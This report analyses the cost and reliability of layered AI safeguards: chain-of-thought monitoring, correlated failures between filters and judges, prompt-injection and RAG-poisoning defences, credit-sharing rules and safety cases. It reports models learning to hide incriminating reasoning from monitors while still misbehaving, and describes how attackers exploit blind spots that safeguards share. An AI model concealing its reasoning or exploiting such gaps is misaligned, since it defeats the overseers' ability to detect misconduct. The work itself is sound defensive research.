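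An obvious next step is to reward the model for reasoning that passes the monitor. The OpenAI researchers found that a little of this produced more capable and better-behaved models. But OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports that the company's earlier research showed a model can learn to leave incriminating thoughts out of its reasoning and misbehave anyway. ("RL" is reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.) The company therefore has a policy against grading written reasoning in training. If a model did learn to hide its thoughts, the monitor would cost as much as before and report fewer problems, which its owner could easily mistake for success.

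Korbak and colleagues say that training on a model's written reasoning might teach it to reason in safer ways, and could help people supervise work whose results are hard to check. They think a developer could reasonably do this if it made the model much safer and the monitor only slightly less useful, but they object to making that trade without measuring it.

Developers have already graded models' reasoning during training by accident. In 2026, OpenAI discovered that it had done this with several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. Its tests showed no clear harm to monitoring, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. The safety organisation Redwood Research replied, in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, that the evidence rules out a huge effect but is compatible with serious damage. Anthropic made a similar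 mistake. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error exposed about 8 percent of Claude Mythos's reasoning to the system that assigned rewards, and also affected two earlier models.

A monitor can lose value even when nobody has trained against it. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines two warning signs: how well a model can reason without writing anything down, and how well it can control what it writes. Better basic training improves unwritten reasoning, and reinforcement learning can improve control over what the model writes. OpenAI concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable, although both signs are imperfect measures.

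Cutting costs can also make monitoring less effective. Written reasoning is expensive, so developers train models to keep it short. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, trained one of OpenAI's open models this way and found that its reasoning became less complete and harder to follow. Shorter reasoning also gives the monitor less to read, so the monitor costs less to run but becomes less effective.

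Anwar and colleagues recovered part of the loss with an extra stage of training that rewards the model when its reasoning makes its answer easier to predict. On science questions, this restored 56 percent of what the monitor had lost through shortening and kept 80 percent of the savings. On competition mathematics, which the extra training had not covered, it restored only 24 percent.

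## When safeguards fail together

Two safeguards that don't interfere with each other can still protect less together than their separate test results suggest, because they may miss the same attacks. Developers seldom measure this overlap. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) contains the complaint that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth."

Working out that worth takes one number besides the two miss rates. The correlation, *r*, is 0 if the safeguards miss attacks independently and 1 if they miss exactly the same ones. When each misses a share *p* of attacks, the share that gets past both is

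$$P(\text{both miss}) = p^2 + r\,p(1-p)$$

The first term is what independence would give, and the second is the extra overlap. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general version, for safeguards with different miss rates:

$$P(\text{both miss}) = p_1p_2 + r\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

If two safeguards each miss 10 percent of attacks and their failures are independent, 1 percent of attacks get past both. A correlation of 0.3 between their failures raises that share to 3.7 percent.

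### What correlation does to the price

Suppose each safeguard costs $900,000 a year and every attack would succeed without them. The first safeguard cuts the success rate from 100 to 10 percent, at $10,000 per percentage point. The second has only ten points left to work on:

| Correlation | Attacks that pass both | Points the second removes | Its cost per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 9 | $100,000 |
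| 0.3 | 3.7% | 6.3 | $143,000 |
| 0.6 | 6.4% | 3.6 | $250,000 |
| 0.9 | 9.1% | 0.9 | $1,000,000 |
| 1 | 10% | 0 | No points to buy |

The second safeguard removes *p*(1 − *p*)(1 − *r*), so correlation multiplies its cost per point by 1/(1 − *r*). Its price is $900,000 in every row, and its overhead would also stay the same, so a developer could not tell from either figure when the second safeguard was nearly useless.

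A safeguard that does worse when tested alone can therefore be the better purchase. Suppose the developer could instead buy a second safeguard that misses 30 percent of attacks, but independently of the first. Then 3 percent of attacks would get past both, compared with 3.7 percent if the second safeguard were the more accurate one, with a correlation of 0.3.

With harmless requests, correlation helps. If each safeguard wrongly blocks a share *q* of them, and either one can block a request, the total share refused is

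$$2q - \left[q^2 + r\,q(1-q)\right]$$

When each safeguard wrongly refuses 2 percent of harmless requests (*q* = 2 percent), the pair refuses 3.96 percent if the false refusals are independent, 3.4 percent if their correlation is 0.3, and 2 percent if both safeguards refuse the same requests. A chemist refused by one filter loses nothing more if the other would also have refused. The correlation between false refusals can differ from the correlation between misses, and a developer would ideally want a high correlation between false refusals and a low one between misses.

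Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open model, on 100 harmless prompts. When they ran the safeguards one at a time, 60 prompts were refused under at least one of them. Independent refusals would have affected 81, so the safeguards tended to refuse the same prompts. But when all seven ran together, the system refused 83 prompts, and the overlap no longer reduced the total. Those 83 included 23 that the model had answered under every safeguard separately. Two of the safeguards alter the prompt or the model's instructions, and the combination produced refusals that neither caused alone.

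### Why separate safeguards miss the same things

Safeguards' failures can be correlated even when the safeguards have no connection to each other. Suppose two filters each miss 5 percent of easy attacks, which make up nine in ten, and 55 percent of hard ones, which make up the rest. Each filter then misses 10 percent overall. Even if the filters fail independently within each group, 3.25 percent of attacks get past both, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.25. Hard attacks raise both filters' miss rates at once, much as a cold snap raises the risk of outages across a fleet of gas plants.

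*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) takes the general form of this argument from a model by Eckhardt and Lee. The rate at which two safeguards fail together equals the product of their average failure rates plus a covariance, which is positive whenever the same cases tend to be difficult for both.

Software engineers once hoped to avoid such failures through N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and a voting step picks the majority answer. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. Students at two universities wrote the versions without communicating with one another. In a million random test cases, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures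 were independent.

Some proponents of the method attacked the experiment. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that critics had misdescribed it, and that it concerned only one aspect of the method, whether versions fail independently. Voting could still be worthwhile even if versions don't fail independently.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI and examined both questions. They gave the original specification to five coding-agent systems, using 23 models and three programming languages, and got 48 programs that passed the entry test. Two or more programs failed together in 429 of a million cases, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many of the faulty programs made the same geometric error of using the circle through three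 points instead of the smallest circle that contains them, which the specification called for.

Switching to a different agent system reduced shared failures only a little. Among pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 65 percent of those from the same system failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 55 percent of those from different systems. Majority votes among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 per million cases to 131. That drop somewhat overstates the benefit of voting, because more than half of all the failures came from one very bad program, which any two sound ones can outvote.

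Nogueira and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, propose expressing such results as the share that voting delivers of the gain it would bring if failures were independent. For two equally accurate safeguards, the equivalent share is 1 − *r*. Ghanem reports that in their tests of 12 models on 224 programming problems, votes among five programs delivered less than half of the gain.

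Nuclear engineers have quantified shared failures for decades. Their simplest measure, the beta factor, is the share of a component's failures that come from a cause that also disables identical components, such as a design fault or a maintenance mistake repeated on every unit. Suppose a reactor has two identical backup pumps, each of which fails to start once in 1,000 attempts, and the beta factor is 5 percent. If the pumps failed independently, the chance of both failing would be one in a million. Shared causes alone make it 50 in a million. Adding a third identical pump would barely reduce that risk, although it would cut the risk to one in a billion if failures were independent.

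The beta factor thus sets a minimum failure probability that adding similar layers can't reduce. To estimate the factor, analysts must judge which components belong together. The NRC, the American nuclear regulator, groups components that share features such as purpose, manufacturer, maintenance and environment. It also warns that modelling uncertainties can lead analysts to overestimate shared failures, so errors don't always make a system look safer than it is. Estimating the factor is harder for AI developers, because they lack decades of operating records and their safeguards change every few months.

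### Shared blind spots in language models

Many safeguards are themselves language models, and different language models make similar mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with a third if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a larger collection of 349 models, where most questions had more options, they chose the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent at random. More accurate models agreed more often on their errors, even after the researchers accounted for shared developers and similar sizes.

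Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, in a study of 130 models. They compared only models from different developers and corrected for the agreement expected from high accuracy alone. Question difficulty did not seem to explain the trend. If it continues, upgrading two safeguards to more capable models could reduce what each one misses but make their remaining misses overlap more.

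Neither result gives a value of *r* for safeguards. The 60 percent measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong. If two filters can only block or allow, they always give the same wrong answer when both miss an attack, so this measure isn't informative for them. Exam questions are also only a rough proxy for attacks.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured the overlap in actual safeguards. These were gates that check an AI agent's actions, such as deleting a database, before the agent takes them. One gate was a list of 174 fixed text patterns, and four others were language models acting as judges. The test set included 560 actions that a gate should block.

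Two of the judges each missed 10.5 percent of those actions. If their misses had been independent, 1.1 percent of the actions would have got past both, but 5.2 percent did, which implies a correlation of about 0.43. The second judge caught 30 of the 59 actions that the first had missed, compared with about 53 expected under independence. Each extra catch therefore cost about three quarters more than the judges' separate scores would suggest. Pairing a judge with the pattern list worked much better. The list missed 13.4 percent by itself, but only 1.3 percent got past both the list and a judge, close to the 1.4 percent expected under independence.

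Using a judge from another company did little to reduce the overlap in misses. A DeepSeek model's misses overlapped with those of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models about as much as the misses of Anthropic's models overlapped with one another.

Yang also found that a gate's accuracy was a poor guide to how much it added to a stack. Extra patterns for cloud services cut the list's miss rate by a fifth, but they added nothing to a stack that already had the list and three judges, because the judges were already catching those actions. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 86 percent of dangerous actions by itself. But for each set of three judges, it caught two or three actions that the judges had failed to stop, if requests for human review count as failures.

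These results don't show that text patterns are a dependable second layer. The main list missed 53 percent of the dangerous actions in the part of the test set that its rules were not written for. On another research team's data, the overlap between its misses and the judges' misses was about midway between the level expected if they were independent and the maximum their miss rates allowed. Even on Yang's own data, where the tests detected no correlation between the list and the judges, they could not rule out a moderate one.

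### Cheap techniques with the same weaknesses

Safeguards that change the model itself are harder to compare in this way, because the most important failures may appear only in systems more capable than today's. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) used argument to assess which of seven conditions could defeat each of seven techniques for making AI systems behave as people intend.

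Three of the techniques train a model on judgements of its work made by people, by another AI that applies written principles, or by a supervisor weaker than the model ("weak-to-strong" training). In debate, two AIs argue opposite sides and a person picks the winner. Representation engineering, which includes circuit-breaking, alters the patterns inside a model that correspond to ideas such as honesty. Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals. In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task among weaker AIs, and developers train a stronger AI on the combined result.

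The first condition in the table is the safety tax, which means that a technique fails if developers won't accept the extra burden of using it. "Emergent misalignment" means that training a model on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in unrelated areas. "Yes" means that the condition could defeat the technique, and an asterisk marks an entry that conflicts with what Dung and Mai write elsewhere in the paper.

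| Technique | High safety tax | Extreme or sudden gains in capability | Early deception by the model | Collusion between AIs | Emergent misalignment | Judging work as hard as doing it | Good behaviour that doesn't carry over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI feedback | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
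| Debate | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representation engineering | No* | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes* |
| Scientist AI | Yes | Unclear* | No | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | No* | No* | No | No | Yes |

The three feedback techniques have a low safety tax, but five of the six other conditions for failure could defeat all three. Dung and Mai attribute this to the method the techniques share, which is to adjust a conventionally trained model using ratings or labels. Scientist AI and iterated amplification avoid most of these weaknesses but carry a high safety tax. A developer who adopted the techniques with the lowest safety tax first could therefore end up with three layers that fail under the same conditions.

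The conflicting entries weaken part of that pattern. In the text, Dung and Mai write that iterated amplification may be prone to both deception and collusion, which would give it four weaknesses instead of two. They also write that great capability is a weakness of Scientist AI, which the table marks "unclear". Scientist AI would still have few weaknesses, but iterated amplification would no longer stand out.

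Representation engineering matters even more to the argument about cost. The table marks it as affordable, with only two weaknesses. Dung and Mai first call it a low-cost procedure but later give it a "moderate" safety tax. If its cost is low, the low-cost techniques would include one that fails differently from the rest, so low cost itself wouldn't be the problem. They recommend research on combining it with debate. According to the table, both could fail together only if good behaviour learned in training doesn't carry over to new situations. Later in the text, they treat representation engineering as safe from that failure too.

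Dung and Mai stress that their analysis is theoretical, and they didn't test the techniques against one another. A "yes" means only that a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing in that condition, so *r* can't be calculated from two matching rows. Counting the entries also treats all seven conditions as equally likely. The costly techniques may also be hard to add to the cheap ones. Scientist AI, for example, would need an entirely different kind of training, and it isn't clear that developers could fit it into their current methods.

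### Attackers and weather

Building wind farms doesn't make calm spells more frequent, so planners can use past weather to estimate how often their plants will fail together, with some allowance for a changing climate. Attackers, by contrast, respond to what a developer builds, and as Ghanem points out, they exploit a mistake again once they have found it.

In the example with easy and hard attacks, 3.25 percent of attempts got past both filters because only one in ten was hard. Suppose attackers notice that hard attacks work better and stop trying easy ones. Each filter now misses 55 percent of attempts, and 30 percent get past both. Successful attacks are nine times as frequent, although the filters haven't changed. The correlation *r* has fallen from 0.25 to zero because the filters fail independently among hard attacks, so a developer who monitored only *r* would think the pair had improved.

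Attackers can also create a new overlap between safeguards. If several learn from the same public text, someone who plants misleading material in it may corrupt them all at once.

Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiments show how much the choice of attack matters. One of their filters, which looks for unnatural text, blocked every prompt in one class of attack and none in another. Their strongest safeguard, a separate model that checks requests and replies, let through 3 percent of attempts under one attack method and 19 percent under a second, although the second used only a thirtieth as much search effort.

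They also compared attacks on single safeguards with attacks on whole stacks. For a stack of six safeguards that excluded the strongest one, the separate tests predicted that 47 percent of attacks would succeed, but 57 percent did when the attack program targeted the whole stack. The best of the six alone allowed 65 percent, so more than half of the expected improvement disappeared. In the four pairs they tested, adding the second safeguard did not measurably reduce the share of successful attacks, so its cost per point of risk removed was effectively infinite.

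A stack can in principle do better than such predictions, because a single prompt has to get past every layer, and few prompts may be able to. But all five stacks where Alotaibi and Ahmed could see a clear difference did worse than predicted. Most of those safeguards were weak and the model was old, so the gap may be a different size in a commercial system.

Most of the overlap may not come from the safeguards either. Correlations between pairs of the six weaker safeguards ranged from 0.49 to 0.65, but two separate runs of the same attack on the unprotected model had a correlation of 0.62, mostly because some harmful requests were easier to get answered than others. Replacing one of these safeguards with a different design might therefore do little to reduce the overlap, and making the model itself refuse those easier requests might do more.

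### Choosing layers that differ

To reduce correlated failures, Yang recommends choosing layers that work by different mechanisms and then testing the assembled stack. Anthropic's pairing of a probe with a classifier worked well, apparently because the two use different mechanisms. By the formula, an equally accurate but independent second safeguard would be worth up to about 75 percent more money than one with the judges' correlation of 0.43.

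Ghanem suggests using tools that don't learn from data, such as proof checkers and programs that scan code for known types of fault. These don't share a language model's weaknesses, but they cover only the faults their makers thought of. In theory, safeguards deliberately chosen to differ can even outperform independent ones, if the second is strongest where the first is weak. Their failures are then negatively correlated, so if each misses 10 percent of attacks, fewer than 1 percent get past both.

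Two safeguards can have separate research literatures, teams and costs and still leave the same gap, so their names and descriptions are not enough to show whether they will fail together. Goel and colleagues mention that researchers proposed unlearning as a complement to refusal training, and later work found that the two do much the same thing to a model.

As a stack of safeguards improves, its layers fail together less often, so measuring the rate of joint failure takes more test cases. Yang's five gates all missed the same action in only 2 of 560 cases. That result is compatible with a true rate from about 0.04 to 1.3 percent, and a developer would need thousands more cases to narrow the range much. The tests also included no attacker who adapted to the gates, so Yang warns against treating near-independence as protection from someone who targets a gap they share. To test for that kind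 of attack, the developer has to pay people to attack the whole stack, and pay them again when a layer changes.

The developer also has to notice the change. Yang requested one version of a Claude model for 112 batches of judgements and got an older version in 50 of them. In 36 of those 50, the only sign of the switch was a field in the log that recorded which model had answered.

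## How the cost of a whole set of safeguards could be worked out

Suppose a developer faces 100 harmful attempts a year and can choose among three safeguards. A and B cost $1 million a year each, and C costs $2 million. All these numbers are invented. The developer tests every combination on the same 100 attempts:

| Safeguards | Cost, $ million | Attempts stopped | Attempts that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
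| None | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| A | 1 | 80 | 20 |
| B | 1 | 75 | 25 |
| C | 2 | 40 | 60 |
| A and B | 2 | 84 | 16 |
| A and C | 3 | 92 | 8 |
| B and C | 3 | 90 | 10 |
| All three | 4 | 95 | 5 |

For a developer that already has A, C is a better purchase than B. Adding C would stop another 12 attempts for $2 million, or about $167,000 each, while adding B would stop another 4 for $1 million, or $250,000 each. On its own, B costs about $13,300 for each attempt it stops and C costs $50,000, but those figures don't help this developer choose between them.

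The ranking changes because B mostly stops attempts that A already stops. B stops three quarters of all attempts but only 4 of the 20 that A lets through, while C stops two fifths of all attempts but 12 of those 20. Similarly, Dung and Mai think research should often favour techniques that fail in different conditions from the others over techniques that fail less often but at the same time as the others.

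### Sharing out the credit

Anyone who wants a separate price for each safeguard has to decide how many of the 95 stopped attempts to credit to it. The first-in and last-in credits that grid planners calculate for power plants are two possible rules. A third is the Shapley value, named after the mathematician who proposed it in 1953. It is the average of what a safeguard adds over every order in which the developer could install the set:

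$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here *N* is the full set of *n* safeguards, *S* is any group of them that excludes safeguard *i*, and *v*(*S*) is the number of attempts that group stops. The fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the safeguards in *S* come before *i*.

Three safeguards can be added in six possible orders. A comes first in two of them and adds 80 each time. It comes second in two more, adding 9 after B and 52 after C. It comes last in the remaining two and adds 5 each time. The average amount A adds is 231 / 6, or 38.5.

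| Rule | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-in | 80 | 75 | 40 | 195 |
| Last-in | 5 | 3 | 11 | 19 |
| Shapley | 38.5 | 35 | 21.5 | 95 |

If the safeguards are simple filters that don't affect one another, the test results imply that 24 attempts would fail against any of the three, 52 against exactly two and 19 against only one. First-in credit counts the 24 three times and the 52 twice. Last-in credit counts only the 19. The Shapley value divides each stopped attempt equally among the safeguards that would have stopped it, so the credits add up to 95. They also add up to 95 when safeguards affect one another, because adding all three in any order takes the total number of stopped attempts from 0 to 95.

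*CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) describes the Shapley value as the only rule that meets four conditions. Credits must add up to the total, safeguards that contribute equally must get equal credit, a safeguard that contributes nothing must get no credit, and a safeguard's credit for two separate tasks combined must equal the sum of its credits for each. These conditions are reasonable for dividing credit fairly, but none of them concerns which safeguards to buy.

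By Shapley credit, B costs about $29,000 per attempt stopped and C about $93,000, so C still appears to cost more than three times as much as B. A developer that bought the two safeguards with the most credit would choose A and B, which stop 84 attempts, even though A and C would stop 92. The average is misleading for a developer that already has A, because it includes orders in which B is installed before A. *How Jailbreak Attacks Inform Safety Alignment* (2026) found a related problem in choosing jailbreaks for safety training, where the attacks that contributed most did not necessarily make the best set.

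The rankings can also disagree in real tests. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) reports results for every combination of three layers around chatbots that look things up in a collection of documents. One layer screens the user's message. Another labels each piece of text so that the model knows which text may give it instructions, and it also scans the retrieved documents. The last checks the reply. Without protection, attackers succeeded 71.4 percent of the time, and all three layers together cut this by 60.1 percentage points. The table shows the credit for each layer by each rule, in percentage points:

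| Rule | Message screen | Labels | Reply check | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-in | 27.2 | 19.6 | 32.8 | 79.6 |
| Last-in | 11.1 | 15.4 | 20.2 | 46.7 |
| Shapley | 18.1 | 16.5 | 25.5 | 60.1 |

The message screen is more effective than the labels when each works alone, and it also has the higher Shapley credit. But the labels are the better addition to a chatbot that already has the reply check, because they remove another 16.2 points, compared with 11.9 for the message screen, and delay the reply by about 12 milliseconds instead of 21. The paper concludes that the layers' combined effect exceeds the sum of their individual contributions, but in its own figures the combined effect is 60.1 and the sum is 79.6.

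### The cheapest set that meets a limit

A developer can avoid dividing credit altogether by setting a limit on residual risk, which is the risk that remains once all safeguards are in place, and then looking for the cheapest set that meets it. In the invented example, the answer depends on how many of the 100 attempts the developer is willing to let through:

| Limit | Cheapest set | Cost, $ million |
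|---|---|---|
| 20 | A | 1 |
| 16 | A and B | 2 |
| 10 | A and C, or B and C | 3 |
| 8 | A and C | 3 |
| 5 | All three | 4 |
| 4 | No set is good enough | – |

B belongs in the cheapest set at a limit of 16, drops out at 8 and returns at 5, so whether it is worth its price depends on the limit. Adding the safeguard that stops the most attempts per dollar at each step can also cost more than necessary. At a limit of 16, a developer that has A and adds C for this reason spends $3 million when $2 million would have been enough.

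This method needs a threat model, which describes who the attackers are, what they want, how often they try and what they can afford. Without one, "100 attempts" has no clear meaning. The method also needs tests of combinations of safeguards and a chosen limit.

The costs have to be measured in those tests too, because one safeguard can change what another costs to run. Suppose B screened traffic for C, as the small classifier does in Anthropic's cascade, and reduced C's cost from $2 million to $500,000. The full set would then cost $2.5 million, which is less than A and C cost without B. If the set still stopped 95 attempts, B would be worth buying for what it saved on C, even though it stops few additional attempts.

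A limit on harm is not enough by itself, because a system that refuses everything would meet it. In the master's thesis *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases*, Yingyan He (2026) tested an assistant for questions about British building regulations. Attackers planted false documents to make it give wrong values, such as the wrong width for an escape stair. One defence filtered out documents not on an approved list, another checked facts against a table of known values, and the last withheld answers it could not confirm.

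With all three defences running, no attack succeeded, but the assistant answered only 20 percent of the questions under attack and got 17 percent right. With the document filter alone, 2.3 percent of attacks succeeded, and the assistant answered every question and got 86 percent right. A developer who allowed at most 1 percent of attacks to succeed, but set no limit on refusals, would have to reject the system with only the document filter, even though it is more useful.

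The layers also interacted strongly. The document filter raised the share of correct answers under attack by 43.5 percentage points when it was the only defence, but by only 14.8 points when the answer check was already running. The results cover only one system and one set of documents, but they are more credible than those of many such tests because he registered the hypotheses before running the attacks.

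A developer therefore needs at least two limits, one on the rate of successful attacks and one on the rate of false refusals, and has to measure both rates for each set of safeguards. False refusals are easy to mismeasure. In the chatbot results, the full set reportedly blocked 4.8 percent of harmless queries, although the message screen, which runs first, blocked 5.1 percent by itself. Adding later layers should not have released any of those queries, so the refusal figures need some caution.

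### How many tests?

A developer can combine *n* safeguards into 2ⁿ − 1 different sets, which is 7 for three safeguards, 31 for five and 1,023 for ten. The order of installation can also matter, for example when a developer both prunes a model and makes it unlearn something. If it does, ten safeguards allow almost ten million arrangements.

If the safeguards are filters that only block or allow, the developer can run each one once on the same attempts, record its decisions and calculate the result of every combination from the records. With ten filters, ten runs are enough to cover all 1,023 possible sets. This method doesn't work for safeguards that retrain the model or rewrite the prompt, and it doesn't measure how well a particular set would stop new attacks designed against it.

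The records should also include the model with no safeguards. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran 800 attack prompts through the unprotected model and through each of their seven safeguards. Two safeguards blocked none of the prompts and returned exactly the unprotected model's replies. Two others blocked only 7 and 30. The failures of these four safeguards matched almost perfectly because the safeguards barely did anything to those prompts. Someone who compared only these four might have blamed a weakness shared by their designs.

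For other safeguards, a developer could test the full set, the full set with each safeguard removed, and every pair. With ten safeguards that takes 56 tests, though it would miss some effects that appear only when three or more are present. A developer considering one change to an existing system needs even fewer, because it can test only the sets it might switch to.

### What developers do now

Safety engineers judge a tool by whether it closes gaps in the defences that people already have. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) argues that AI agents are mostly not tested this way. But developers of layered defences often test the layers together, most simply by removing one and counting how many more attacks succeed.

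This measures last-in credit, which is the right number for deciding whether to remove a single safeguard but is easy to misuse for larger changes. In the invented example, removing A from the full set lets 5 more attempts through, removing B lets 3 more through, and removing both lets 55 more through. A developer who saw only the first two figures might conclude that both safeguards are nearly useless and drop them, expecting to let 8 more attempts through.

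Even for one safeguard, the result depends on what "removing" means. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, studied BARBICAN, a gateway their own research group had built to check the requests that AI agents send to outside tools. Cheap rules handle the clear cases, and a small AI classifier handles the borderline ones. The gateway blocks any request that remains unresolved.

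Of 25,000 test prompts, 7,453 reached the classifier, and 97 percent of those were attacks. Switching the classifier off changed between 12 and 674 decisions, depending on how the gateway handled the prompts the classifier would have classified and which outcomes counted as a block. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş then left the classifier in place but made it give the same answer every time. Even when it labeled every borderline prompt harmless, the gateway released only 152 of them, all attacks.

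A better classifier could therefore hardly improve the system, because there were no harmless prompts for it to save from being blocked. Replacing the existing classifier with a much stronger one barely changed the results. The gateway's policy of blocking unresolved cases provided most of the protection at almost no cost, but a simple removal test could have made the classifier appear responsible for it.

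Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş also reviewed 19 layered defences. Sixteen measured the contribution of their parts by removing them or testing them separately, but only one clearly stated what happened to the traffic that a removed part would have checked. None tried a fixed answer. The sample is small and not systematic, but it suggests many published removal results are hard to interpret.

### Safety cases

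A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is below some level. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents one for a hypothetical AI assistant with refusal training, classifiers, identity checks, account bans, rewards for reported jailbreaks and rapid repairs. This safety case is probably the closest existing model for choosing a set of safeguards that keeps risk under a limit.

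It measures protection by how much the safeguards slow attackers down. Experts write a representative list of harmful requests, and paid attackers try to get useful answers to them from the protected assistant. Suppose a novice needs answers to 100 requests and could get ten a day without safeguards. If getting past the safeguards takes an extra half day per request, the project takes 60 days instead of 10, and fewer people will persist that long.

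The developer then estimates the yearly risk:

$$R = a\,D \int_0^\infty p(t)\,f(t)\,dt$$

Here *a* is the number of attempts a year and *D* is the damage from a successful one. *p*(*t*) is the chance that an attacker succeeds after spending time *t*, and *f*(*t*) describes how much time attackers are willing to spend. The developer calculates *R* with and without the protected assistant, and the difference is the risk the assistant adds. If 50 people a year made an attempt, and the assistant raised their average chance of success from 0.1 to 0.3 percent, it would add one successful attack every ten years.

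The main test covers most of the safeguards together, so the result reflects any overlap between them. Account bans are simulated, because attackers who kept losing their accounts would have less time to look for weaknesses. The testers tell an attacker when a ban would have happened and add a separate team's estimate of the time needed to get a new account. A ban therefore counts only when the other safeguards have detected something suspicious, as it would in practice.

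The argument also covers what happens after release. In one simulation, a jailbreak suddenly defeats all the safeguards, and the risk takes three months to exceed the limit. Under those assumptions, a developer that could respond within one month would be fast enough. Clymer and colleagues warn that the approach is hard to justify for harms that need only a few requests.

Google DeepMind also plans to use safety cases to show that the risk of misuse is "tolerably low", according to its paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). If a model could cause serious harm, the safety case has to cover the model's safeguards as well as its abilities.

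### Who sets the limit?

Clymer and colleagues leave the limit as a variable, *T*, for the developer to set. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's first safety policy defined levels of protection meant to keep catastrophic risk acceptable and committed the company to pause if it couldn't provide them in time. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) no longer promises to reach an acceptable level of risk regardless of what competitors do. Anthropic argues that if only the careful companies paused, the least careful would set the pace of AI development.

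For models that could help people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons, the policy recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that people who use or steal the model won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. This limit applies to the whole system, but the policy doesn't put a number on "significantly". Anthropic's own plan also requires one part of the system, its classifiers, to be at least as robust as the first Constitutional Classifiers. A developer could meet that minimum and still fail the broader test if, for example, somebody stole the model.

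The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to a fixed limit. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that companies must define measurable levels of risk in advance and may release a model only when all its systemic risks are acceptable. They decide what is acceptable, but they can't loosen the standard just before a release. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin adds that companies must allow a safety margin for gaps in their tests and for the chance that someone gets around the safeguards. Grid planners used to add a margin to peak demand for a similar purpose.

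GovAI notes that companies' safety frameworks also served as a foundation for California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. But if each company chooses its own risk limit, the cheapest acceptable set of safeguards can cost one developer much less than another just because the first accepts more risk.

### What grid planners have that AI developers don't

Grid planners work to a common reliability standard, such as shortages on no more than one day in ten years. That number is a convention, and a different one would be defensible, but accepting it lets planners compare equally reliable sets of plants on cost alone. AI developers could adopt a similar convention without first settling the ideal level of risk.

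Agreeing on the unit would be harder, because blocked attacks have no market price. The 5 attempts that get past all three safeguards in the invented example could be requests for information found in any library, or one could be a universal jailbreak that the attacker posts online. Expected damage would be a better unit than attempts, but it depends on the very uncertain estimates of *a* and *D*.

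Electricity planners also have years of hourly records of demand, weather and breakdowns, and blackouts are easy to detect. A successful misuse attempt, however, may look like an ordinary conversation in the AI developer's records. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that real-world evidence of effectiveness varies between safeguards.

Tests can fill only part of the gap. If 3,000 independent attempts all fail, a developer can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than one in 1,000 attempts of that kind would succeed. To be as confident of a rate below one in a million, it would need about three million failed attempts, and it would have to repeat the test for each set of safeguards it wanted to compare. Real attackers will also try things that were not in the test, so the developer's results go out of date sooner than a grid planner's.

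AI developers have it easier than grid operators in two respects. A developer can often assemble the actual set of safeguards and attack it before release, whereas a grid operator can't build a fleet of wind farms just to test it and has to rely on simulation. A developer that runs all its own safeguards also doesn't need to divide the credit among them. Grid operators do, because they pay separate companies for reliable capacity. AI developers could face a similar problem if they bought safeguards from several suppliers and paid each for the attacks it stopped.

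### Would anyone trust the result?

A sceptic could reasonably say that figures for a whole system rest on too many guesses. Nobody knows how many people will try to misuse a model or how long they will persist, and a developer could adjust these guesses until its preferred set of safeguards met the limit. But almost anyone with access to the system can check that a classifier uses 1 percent more computing.

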